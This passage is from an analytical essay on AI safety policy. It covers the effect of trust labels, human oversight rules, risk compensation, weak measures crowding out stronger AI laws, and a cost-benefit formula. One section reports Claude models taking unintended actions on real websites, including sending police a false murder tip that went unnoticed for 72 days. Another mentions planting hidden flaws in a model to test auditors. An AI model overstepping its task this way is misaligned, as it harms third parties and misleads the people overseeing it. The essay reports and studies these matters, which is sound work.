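Some of these experiments found that labels increase trust. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about low-stakes uses of AI, such as choosing music, and high-stakes ones, such as medical diagnosis. A certification label raised trust and willingness to use AI for both, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. In the three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes*, a simple label also increased trust and intention to use AI. An incorrect label may therefore mislead people most when the stakes are high.

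Other studies found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally made no difference, though they raised trust among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted *verification*, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended, even though the seals for it were the ones they understood least.

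In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. A control group had a human adviser. The others had an automated adviser with no quality mark, one certified by an agency, or one verified by mathematicians. The quality mark had almost no effect on how much people trusted the adviser or how much they invested.

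A label can also change people's general impression of a technology without changing how they judge particular cases. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The "trustworthy" group thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent than the "reliable" group did, but the two groups did not differ in how they judged specific scenarios.

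*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one explanation for the conflict, which is that labels have the most effect when a system is moderately trustworthy. A label adds little if people already trust the system, and it won't persuade them if they strongly distrust it. This is plausible, but Wischnewski and colleagues used it to interpret a result they already had, so it still needs to be tested separately. Differences in who issued the label could also explain some of the conflict.

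Who gives an assurance probably matters outside the laboratory too. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the public is growing more sceptical of companies' safety claims, and polls suggest that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to either self-assessment or direct government testing. People may therefore discount a clean result from a company's own test but believe one from an outside auditor. That trust makes a good audit more valuable, but also makes an audit that misses a danger more misleading.

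Tausch and colleagues found that people's trust did change substantially when they learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed. Outcomes are a reasonable way to judge an investment adviser, but a poor way to judge protection against a rare disaster. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, even with no protection. A useless measure would therefore probably have a perfect record after ten years.

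### Human oversight of government algorithms

For the largest dangers from AI, the beliefs of consumers matter less than those of the officials and executives who decide where to use it. One safeguard that officials trust is human oversight of the algorithms governments use. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for it. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement.

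All of these policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green argues that the evidence is against this. People tend to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong, and when they do overrule it, they often choose the wrong cases. Where the assumption fails, a rule that puts a person in charge adds little protection.

Green also claims that such rules make flawed algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, so it feels safe adopting a tool it might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame that official.

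One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker kept the method secret. The court let judges keep using the scores, as long as they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not treat a score as the deciding factor. It accepted the program partly because it expected judges to use their discretion, a safeguard that does very little if judges can't tell a good score from a bad one.

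*Loomis* is useful evidence because the court's stated reasons connect trust in a safeguard to permission for a risky practice. It is harder to say how often this happens. An agency that wants to save money might adopt an algorithm with or without an oversight rule, and in that case any reassurance from the rule did not affect the decision. Green does not estimate how many algorithms agencies would have turned down without oversight rules.

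Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. An agency could therefore no longer cite human oversight as a safeguard without first showing that people can do it.

### Does feeling protected lead people to take more risk?

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks, which offsets part of the protection. Researchers call this *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), where he argued that American rules on seat belts and other car safety equipment had not reduced road deaths overall. In his analysis, drivers responded by driving more dangerously, so fewer people in cars died but more pedestrians did.

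Later work on seat belts mostly contradicted him. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states that introduced these laws at different times. They found that greater seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside them.

Antilock brakes are a better case for Peltzman's idea. In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a Munich taxi fleet in which only some cars had these brakes. The two groups of cars had accidents at about the same rate. Observers who rode as passengers, without the drivers knowing their purpose, noted that drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply and stayed in their lanes less well.

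Studies of bicycle helmets and vaccines have found much less evidence of risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen found no support for risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. *Tempest in a teapot* (Kasting and colleagues, 2016) reviewed research on the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. None of the studies of behaviour or infections found that vaccinated people took more sexual risks.

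Most of this research concerns protection that works. Two experiments come closer to testing a failed measure, because the protection did nothing against the risk people faced. In one, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), 80 people played a computer game in which they pumped up a balloon to earn money and lost the money if it burst. Some wore a cycling helmet and others a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye tracker. The helmet couldn't protect anyone from losing money, but the people who wore it took more risks than those who wore the cap.

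In a trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV, Marcus and colleagues (2013) found that participants who believed they had the real drug did not start taking more sexual risks. Half the participants were taking a placebo, and nobody knew who had the real drug. However, everyone in the trial knew that the pill might be a placebo and received regular advice about safer sex, so the trial may show how to prevent false reassurance as much as how rare it is.

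James Hedlund's review *Risky business* (2000) suggests why the results differ. Hedlund concluded that people are more likely to compensate if they notice the measure, it affects them, they have a reason to take more risk and they are free to do so. A taxi driver can feel antilock brakes working and earns more by driving faster, whereas a teenager vaccinated two years ago may hardly think about the vaccine.

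By these standards, an AI company looks more like the taxi driver. It sees its own test results, gains customers by releasing a model sooner and often has considerable freedom to decide when a model is ready. A clean test result could persuade a hesitant company to release a model, or to give an AI agent access to more of the company's systems. But the analogy is imperfect, because a company's decisions can involve many people, and some of them may be employed to doubt its test results. The studies of roads and medicine can suggest when to worry, but they don't show how much extra risk an AI company would take.

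A warning can also lower people's trust in an AI system without much reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that flattered them. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three warnings of increasing severity. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the system by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people said they were slightly less likely to return to it. The warnings had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

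People who wrongly believe a system is safe may not always act on that belief, which is mildly encouraging. But the simplest remedy, telling people that the measure has failed, may change their opinions more than their behaviour. Shutting the measure down, or withdrawing the permissions that people granted because of it, would be more reliable.

### How long does false reassurance last?

The harm from misplaced trust also depends on how long the failure goes unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, which the company says had minimal real-world impact. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that in one case, on 18 July, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Anthropic discovered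 72 days later, on 28 September, and reported to the police on 7 October.

People can go on trusting a safeguard after it has failed, until someone notices the failure. If this false reassurance leads a company to take the same extra risk every month, a failure that goes unnoticed for a year does twelve times the expected harm of one caught after a month. The harm grows faster if the company becomes more confident with each month that passes without a visible problem and gives its AI systems more to do.

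Frequent audits shorten the time between a safeguard's failure and its discovery. If a safeguard is equally likely to fail at any time of year and an audit always catches the failure, the average lag is six months with yearly audits and about two weeks with monthly ones. But an audit that only repeats the standard questions may never catch the kind of problem that Dubiński and colleagues found, however often auditors run it.

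Developers can test an audit by deliberately training a model with a hidden flaw and seeing whether auditors find it without being told what it is. If they miss it, the developer learns that a clean audit is weak evidence of safety before relying on one. The exercise only tests for flaws that somebody has thought to plant, so it can't rule out kinds of failure that nobody has imagined.

Learning that a safeguard has failed does not always end the harm. A company can take an AI agent offline the day it learns of the failure, but it can't recall a model it has published. The delay in discovering a failure therefore matters most when people use that time to do things they can't undo.

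### When does no direct effect become a harmful total effect?

Extra risk leads to extra harm only if the danger is real and the measure does too little to offset the added risk. Let *a* be the amount of some risky activity, such as the number of tasks a company gives to AI agents, and let *h* be the expected harm from each task. Without the measure, the expected harm is *ah*. Suppose the measure reduces the harm per task by a fraction *e*, while the feeling of safety leads the company to increase the number of tasks by a fraction *c*. The expected harm becomes

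*ah*(1 + *c*)(1 − *e*).

The measure makes things worse overall if this is more than *ah*, which happens when

*c* > *e* / (1 − *e*).

If the measure halves the harm per task (*e* = 0.5), the company would have to more than double its use of agents before the measure increased total harm. If it prevents only a tenth of the harm, an increase of just over 11% is enough. If the measure has collapsed and prevents no harm (*e* = 0), any increase in use raises total harm.

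Researchers who study risk compensation usually ask whether people take enough extra risk to cancel out the benefit of a working measure, and for seat belts and helmets the answer seems to be no. But a worthless measure has no benefit to offset the extra risk. If feeling safe leads people to take 5% more risk, a measure that halves the harm per task still reduces total harm by 47.5%, while a worthless one increases it by 5%. Evidence that risk compensation is small is therefore much less reassuring about worthless measures than about working ones.

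The increase counts only if the measure causes it, though. In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain may carry on with Agent-4 whatever the safety tests show, because a rival is close behind. If so, a false sign of safety adds no risk, and *c* is zero. False reassurance does the most damage when it sways people who would have held back after a bad test result or without any test. A race between companies could therefore make false reassurance matter less, even as it increases other risks.

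The people who feel reassured may also not be the ones who suffer. Peltzman worried about pedestrians, who gained nothing from a driver's seat belt. If a company wrongly trusts a safeguard on its AI agents, much of the harm may fall on strangers who never heard of the safeguard. The company then has less reason to find out quickly that it was wrong.

Other responses to a measure can do good. A useless test might lead a company to hire security staff who prevent some other accident, or bring regulators into contact with engineers they will need later. Responses can also do harm in other ways, for example if people who feel safe see less need for further rules. Let *b* be the net reduction in expected harm from all these other responses. For a measure with no direct effect, the total effect is then

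*b* − *cah*,

which is negative when *cah* is greater than *b*. A measure that does nothing directly therefore makes the world more dangerous when the extra activity it encourages does more expected harm than its other consequences prevent.

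## Do weak measures displace stronger ones?

A weak safety measure can also do harm by making a government less likely to adopt a stronger one. This differs from opportunity cost because the government could still afford the stronger measure. For example, a company's promise to test its AI models costs the government nothing, but legislators who hear about the promise may see less need to make testing compulsory.

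Suppose a weak measure removes *W* points of danger and a strong one would remove a further *S*. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the government adopts the strong measure if the weak one does not exist, and *p*₁ the chance if it does. The weak measure's effect, including its influence on the strong one, is

*W* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*S*.

If a strong measure would remove five points of danger and a weak one lowers the chance of getting it from 40% to 30%, the weak measure has to remove half a point itself to break even. If it collapses, it removes nothing, and the expected danger is half a point higher than it would have been without it. But a weak measure might instead raise the strong one's chance, say from 40% to 50%, and then it would reduce the expected danger by half a point even if it collapsed.

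A weak measure could make a stronger one less likely because people think the problem is solved, because attention and expertise go to the measures that already exist, or because a weak law overrides stronger ones.

### When the problem looks solved

Companies sometimes adopt voluntary rules hoping to avoid stricter public ones. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this works on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest company environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tough regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

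Later researchers found little of this effect among the public. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In one, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste made no significant difference to participants' support for a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles.

The other experiment concerned insecticides that harm bees, where Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out. Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose an issue few people have firm views on, added an environmental group's endorsement of Walmart's voluntary efforts and gave everyone arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being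 fixed, which was associated with lower support. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose new rules, which was associated with higher support. These two effects roughly cancelled out.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample, and a drop of less than two points among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information. They did not repeat the tests on activists and officials, who have more influence over laws than most voters.

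#### Nudges and the carbon tax

The best evidence for crowding out comes from six experiments that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published in 2019. Participants imagined being policymakers and decided whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also adopt a *nudge*, a policy that steers people's choices without forcing them. This nudge would require electricity companies to put customers on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

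The table shows the share of participants who would adopt the stronger policy. In the first five rows, participants either had no nudge available or considered both policies together. In the rest, they decided on the tax either before or after deciding on the nudge.

| Participants | Stronger policy | Nudge | Without the nudge, or before it | With the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | Carbon tax | Renewable energy | 70% | 55% |
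| 401 people online | Carbon tax | Renewable energy | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people online | Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | Renewable energy | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people online | Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | Renewable energy | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people online | Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | Retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people online | Carbon tax | Renewable energy | 61% | 43% |
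| 401 people online | Higher social security contributions and benefits | Retirement saving | 59% | 41% |
| 321 public policy graduates | Carbon tax | Renewable energy | 76% | 59% |
| 379 people online | Carbon tax | Renewable energy | 70% | 60% |

Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but support for the carbon tax fell by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). A nudge about retirement saving did not affect support for the tax, so the drop was not just reluctance to adopt two policies at once. The graduates showed the effect despite their training, which matters because more than half of the wider group they came from had held jobs that influenced public policy.

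The effect ran in only one direction. Participants who considered the carbon tax first were just as willing to adopt the nudge afterwards. This suggests that supporters of a strong measure should try to get a decision on it before anyone offers a weak one.

In the last experiment, the researchers found two ways to remove the effect. Telling participants that the nudge would reduce emissions only slightly raised support for the tax from 60% to 72%. Explaining that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised it to 73%. Neither explanation significantly changed support for the nudge. A government may therefore be able to adopt a weak measure without losing support for a strong one if it is honest about how little the weak one does.

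Participants generally rated the nudge, wrongly, as at least as effective as the tax. That mistake partly explains the crowding out, because preferring the cheaper policy would make sense if it worked at least as well. But even participants who knew that the tax worked better were less willing to adopt it when the nudge was available.

#### Studies that found no crowding out

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested 303 people in Iran, 308 Australian students and more than 600 other Australians. Participants rated climate policies aimed at individuals, policies aimed at the whole economy, or a mixture. Some of the Australians took a science quiz instead. The type of policy participants rated did not significantly affect their support for government climate policies or whom they held responsible.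 The only hint of crowding out was that, among the general Australian public, people who said they came across more individual solutions in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy, but this could have many other explanations.

Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues gave some of 2,051 Swiss participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund (*Green Investing and Political Behavior*, 2023). Participants could then donate part of their payout to the campaign for or against the law (University of St. Gallen, *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy*). The offer did not reduce donations or planned votes in favour of the law. The paper's final version (2026) adds a British experiment with similar results and suggests that green investing slightly increases support for green policies.

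These results may be compatible with the carbon-tax experiments. Participants in those experiments imagined that the government could use the nudge against the same problem as the tax, and many had already chosen to adopt the nudge. In the Swiss and Australian experiments, participants were investing their own money or rating ideas, and nobody told them that the government had acted. People may therefore lose interest in a strong policy when they think a weak one has already dealt with the problem, but not when they merely hear that a weak one exists. This explanation fits these results, but nobody designed the experiments to test it. It does not fit a 2017 study by Werfel, cited by Ghasemi and colleagues, in which people became less supportive of higher carbon taxes just by completing a checklist of their own energy-saving habits.

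### Would pledges by AI companies have this effect?

All of these experiments concern the environment or pensions. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on whether AI companies' voluntary commitments reduce support for AI laws, so the best available evidence comes from opinion polls.

Most of the polls suggest that pledges would not satisfy the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in seven countries and finds that people prefer governments to private bodies as the authority over AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters prefer required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of questions calls for some caution. But Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) supports the same conclusion.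 Of the 1,690 American adults it surveyed, 43% thought the AI rules that companies propose were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also reports that people who trust technology companies are no less supportive of regulation than people who don't. A pledge that only makes a company look more trustworthy may therefore have little effect on support for laws. But people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulation, so a pledge that made AI seem less dangerous could still reduce support.

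One result does resemble the carbon-tax experiments. According to the AI Policy Institute, support for banning local data centres falls from 57% to 38% when people can choose AI standards instead. So a milder option can draw support away from a drastic one, but choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake. Companies could still build elsewhere under a local ban, so good standards might well reduce the danger more.

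Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by telling some participants about the commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards, telling others how well the companies had kept them, and asking everyone about a law on testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) already provides the information for the second group, scoring 16 companies on what they promised. On average, the companies earned 64% of the available points for public reporting, but only five earned the point for reporting their safety evaluations and only two the point for sharing information with government. If the carbon-tax results carry over, participants who learned this would support the law as strongly as people who had never heard of the commitments.

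Even a good experiment on the public would miss much of the politics. Kim and colleagues point out that their results offer little evidence about companies that lobby regulators directly. A few dozen legislators and their staff may settle the details of an AI law that most voters never read. A company's pledge could persuade those people, or give them an excuse for a weaker law, without changing public opinion.

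### When attention settles on the existing measure

A weak measure can also displace a stronger one by occupying the people who might have developed the stronger one, even if nobody believes the weak one is enough. Officials write guidance for the weak measure, companies hire staff to comply with it, and researchers study how to improve it. They are then likely to propose repairs to the existing measure.

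Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting access to powerful AI draws attention away from defences closer to the harm. For example, a criminal might use a chatbot to write emails that trick people into giving away their passwords. A developer can try to make its model refuse, but a model often can't distinguish such an email from ordinary marketing. Email providers can block the message whoever or whatever wrote it. If governments and researchers concentrate on controlling models, they may put less work into such filters.

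The claim is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor support it mainly by argument. To show that attention has moved, someone would have to compare how much hospitals, banks and email providers spent on their defences before and after a restriction on AI, and rule out reasons for the change that have nothing to do with AI policy.

Other fields offer some evidence that weak measures displace stronger ones. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) say this happened in behavioural science, their own discipline. They and many of their colleagues had looked for cheap ways to change individual behaviour, such as nudges. The results were disappointingly modest, and they now think the work led many researchers to see policy problems as matters of individual choice instead of looking at the system around people. Their account is useful because they had long shared this approach,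 but it does not show what those researchers would otherwise have done.

Ghasemi and colleagues describe five American experiments that came closer to testing the effect on attention. Participants who had seen policies aimed at individuals later proposed more policies of that kind than participants who had seen system-wide ones. They also rated the system-wide policies as less effective. But Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that proposing policies influenced the later answers, because people tend to suggest things like what they have just read. Their own experiments left out that task and found no effect. The American results might show only that examples shape a person's ideas for the next few minutes, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about years of work by whole institutions.

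Britain's preparations for pandemic influenza, which worked badly against COVID-19, may have displaced planning for other diseases. Their poor performance does not show that they did, because Britain might otherwise have had no pandemic plans at all.

A restriction can also draw attention to other defences. For example, if the government warns hospitals that the delay will be short, they might use it to fix their software. If the government instead presents the restriction as the solution, they have much less reason to hurry. So the risk to other defences may depend more on how a government describes a restriction, and what else it asks people to do, than on the restriction itself.

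### When a weak law overrides stronger ones

Under the US doctrine of *preemption*, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject. The federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A ceiling blocks stricter state rules regardless of what people believe or pay attention to. Even if every voter and legislator in California wanted a stricter rule, the state could not enforce one.

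This question became central in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

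The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop such a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

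The draft would override state laws that govern frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. These include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. It would leave child safety laws and some others alone. Its main rival in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override much the same state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that bill in July 2026. But Hashim identifies three differences that make Anthropic's draft weaker:

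- The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators and requires them to have a licence. Under Anthropic's draft they could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now.
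- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws out of the way, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Hashim also credits the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on company security and ways of dealing with AI systems that escape containment or automate AI research.

Anthropic defended the draft at first. A spokesperson told Politico that it turned proposals the company had been making publicly since June into legal text, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In June, the company had told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Most critics would accept that condition but deny that the draft meets it.

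The criticism soon had some effect. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it promised to change the text. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes) reports that in December chief executive Dario Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that it fell short of a formal bill and that he had not read it himself. He acknowledged mistakes and said his team had gone further than it was supposed to.

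#### Is the draft weaker than what it would replace?

The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but not weaker than existing state laws in every way. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The draft would require outside evaluation, which SB 53 does not. A law like the draft might therefore improve some protections at first but leave people less safe a few years later, if states would otherwise have passed much stronger laws. Hashim thinks such state laws are imminent.

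The case for accepting a weak federal law depends on how likely a stronger one is. Suppose the weak law would remove one point of danger but end any chance of rules that would remove five. Then it is worth passing only if the chance of those rules was below 20%. Two people who agree about everything in the bill could therefore disagree about whether to pass it. Someone who expects Congress and the states to do nothing otherwise should support it, while someone who thinks the alarming AI incidents of summer 2026 have made strict laws likely should oppose it.

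Companies also have a reasonable argument for a single national rule. If fifty states define a dangerous incident differently, a developer has to prepare fifty kinds of report, which may take its safety staff away from more useful work. But this argument supports a strict national rule just as well as a weak one.

Congress could get most of the benefit of national rules with less crowding out. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argues that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Congress could also make the override temporary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years. The states would then regain their powers unless Congress acted, so people who wanted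 stricter rules would not need to win another vote in Congress.

Congress has also let one state go further than the rest. In 1967 it stopped states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but allowed California to apply for permission to set stricter ones. Ten years later it let other states copy California's standards. This let California try stricter rules while carmakers had at most two sets to follow. The arrangement lasted for decades, but in 2025 Congress revoked three of California's permissions, so such an exception depends on continued political support.

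Voters seem more open to preemption than the debate in Washington might suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, but half would let states act only until Congress passes federal rules. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. Many of the half who would let states act temporarily might accept federal rules that states can't exceed, if they thought those rules were good.

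### When a weak rule leads to a stronger one

A weak rule can make a stronger one more likely. If the weak rule requires safety reports, the officials who collect them learn which questions to ask, and the reports may reveal problems that persuade legislators to act. Companies that already comply with a modest rule have less to lose from a slightly stricter one. Legislators can also copy definitions that negotiators have already agreed on.

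American air pollution law started weak and grew stronger. The first federal law, in 1955, paid for research and left control to the states. Congress passed stronger laws in 1963 and 1967, and in 1970 it required national air quality standards. The early research gave later legislators evidence. But public concern about the environment also grew sharply during the 1960s, and might have led to the 1970 law anyway.

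AI companies' voluntary commitments are a more recent test. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and publish information about them. These promises were openly a temporary substitute for law, intended to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks.

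In September 2025, California made this kind of promise a legal duty. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish such a plan and follow it, and allows fines if they don't. Several were already publishing plans voluntarily, which made the law easier to comply with and harder to oppose, and Anthropic endorsed it. This matches what Kim and colleagues found with Walmart, where voluntary efforts made people think the company was less likely to resist regulation.

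However, SB 53 was also a retreat from SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that California's governor vetoed in 2024. After the veto, the governor asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasized transparency. The voluntary plans may have helped SB 53 pass, but they may also have made it easier to settle for a law that mostly requires what companies had already promised.

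A modest law can hold back a stronger one without overriding it, as happened in New York. In June 2025, the state's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. New York's law is still stricter in places, such as requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. But California's law seems to have given New York a reason not to go far beyond it, as well as a text to build on.

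The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House pledges, which suggests that a government does not need a period of voluntary rules before it regulates AI. The pledges may have influenced the details of European rules, since the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to write safety plans much like the ones companies had begun to publish.

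In all three places, it is easier to see how weak rules shaped the content of later laws than to tell whether they made those laws more likely. The influence on content can also work against stricter rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the language on catastrophic risk in Anthropic's leaked draft bill mirrors SB 53, the California law that the bill would override.

Even a weak rule that leads to a strong one can delay it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of companies, activists and regulators, shows that allowing companies to regulate themselves saves administrative costs but leads to delay. A little over two years passed between the White House pledges and SB 53. If California would otherwise have passed a similar law in 2024, the pledges delayed compulsory reporting by a year, but if there would otherwise have been no law until 2030, they brought it forward by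 several years. Delay did limited damage in the case of air pollution because Congress could still clean up the air in 1970. It would matter far more if an AI system did irreversible harm before the stronger law passed.

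## How can the cost of collapse be put into a cost-benefit calculation?

A collapsed measure can cost much more than its budget if people wrongly trust it or drop a stronger measure because of it. A government can include those costs in a cost-benefit calculation with this formula:

*V* = *pB* − (1 − *p*)(*H* + *R* + *qD* − *S*) − *c*

*V* is the measure's expected value compared with doing nothing. The other terms are:

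- *p*: the chance that the measure's scenario assumption holds.
- *B*: the benefit if it holds.
- *H*: the direct harm if it fails, which is zero for a collapse and positive for a reversal.
- *R*: the harm from false reassurance if it fails.
- *q*: how much the measure lowers the chance of a stronger one.
- *D*: how much danger the stronger measure would have removed.
- *S*: the salvage value.
- *c*: the direct cost, which the government pays whether or not the assumption holds.

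Suppose inspecting large data centres costs the equivalent of 1 point of danger and would remove 10 points if dangerous training needs large sites. If it doesn't need them, inspection does no direct harm, but false reassurance adds 1 point of danger. Inspection also makes a stronger measure, worth 5 points, less likely by 20 percentage points. The inspectors' skills are still worth half a point. Excluding the cost of inspection, the loss from failure is then 1 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 = 1.5 points.

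The costs that follow a failure matter most for measures that will probably fail. If the assumption has a 70% chance of holding, *V* is 7 − 0.45 − 1 = 5.55. An analyst who ignored those costs would get 6, which is close enough. If the chance is only 20%, *V* is −0.2, but the analyst would get 1.

*D* is the stronger measure's value in a future where the assumption has failed. If the stronger measure is a treaty to inspect the same large sites, it would have collapsed too, so *D* is zero. *q* is negative if a weak measure makes a stronger one more likely. *B* should already account for any stronger measure that a working measure displaces, because crowding out can happen even when the assumption holds.

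The formula also allows only two outcomes, but a measure such as testing models before release can partly collapse. An analyst would then need a separate probability and result for each degree of failure. Nobody has measured *R* or *q* for an AI safety measure, and evidence from other fields is mixed, so any numbers for them are rough guesses.

### Counting each loss once

*V* has no separate term for opportunity cost because it compares a measure with doing nothing. A government can account for opportunity cost by calculating *V* for every option and choosing the option with the highest value. It can also subtract the best alternative's *V* from the measure's *V* and choose the measure if the result is positive. Both methods lead to the same choice, but combining them counts the alternative twice.

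In the earlier example of three equally expensive measures, A had an expected result of 4.8 and C had 5.0, so A is 0.2 points worse. If an analyst then compared that difference, −0.2, with C's 5.0, A would seem to be 5.2 points worse.

An analyst can make the same mistake when setting *c*. If they value the inspectors' time by the danger the inspectors could have reduced elsewhere, *c* already includes the alternative. In the three-measure example, every option costs the same, so setting *c* to zero doesn't affect the choice.

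False reassurance and crowding out can also overlap. If legislators drop a strict bill because they wrongly believe that a weak law works, the loss belongs in *qD*, and adding it to *R* would count it twice. *R* should include only the extra risks people take, such as releasing a model sooner. *D* should include only the loss of a stronger measure that might have come later, not the loss of the alternative being considered now. If a government chooses A over C, comparing their values already accounts for the loss of C.

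### The three measures again

Measure A removed 8 points of danger if its assumption held and none if the assumption failed. Now suppose the failure is hard to see, so people keep trusting A and take extra risks that add 2 points of danger. A also has a 50% chance of displacing a later measure that would have removed 4 points, which is an expected loss of another 2. With no salvage value, A's result when the assumption fails is −4.

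Suppose measure B does 3 points of direct harm if the assumption fails, but everyone can see the harm. Nobody is falsely reassured, and B displaces nothing. Measure C works equally well whether or not the assumption holds.

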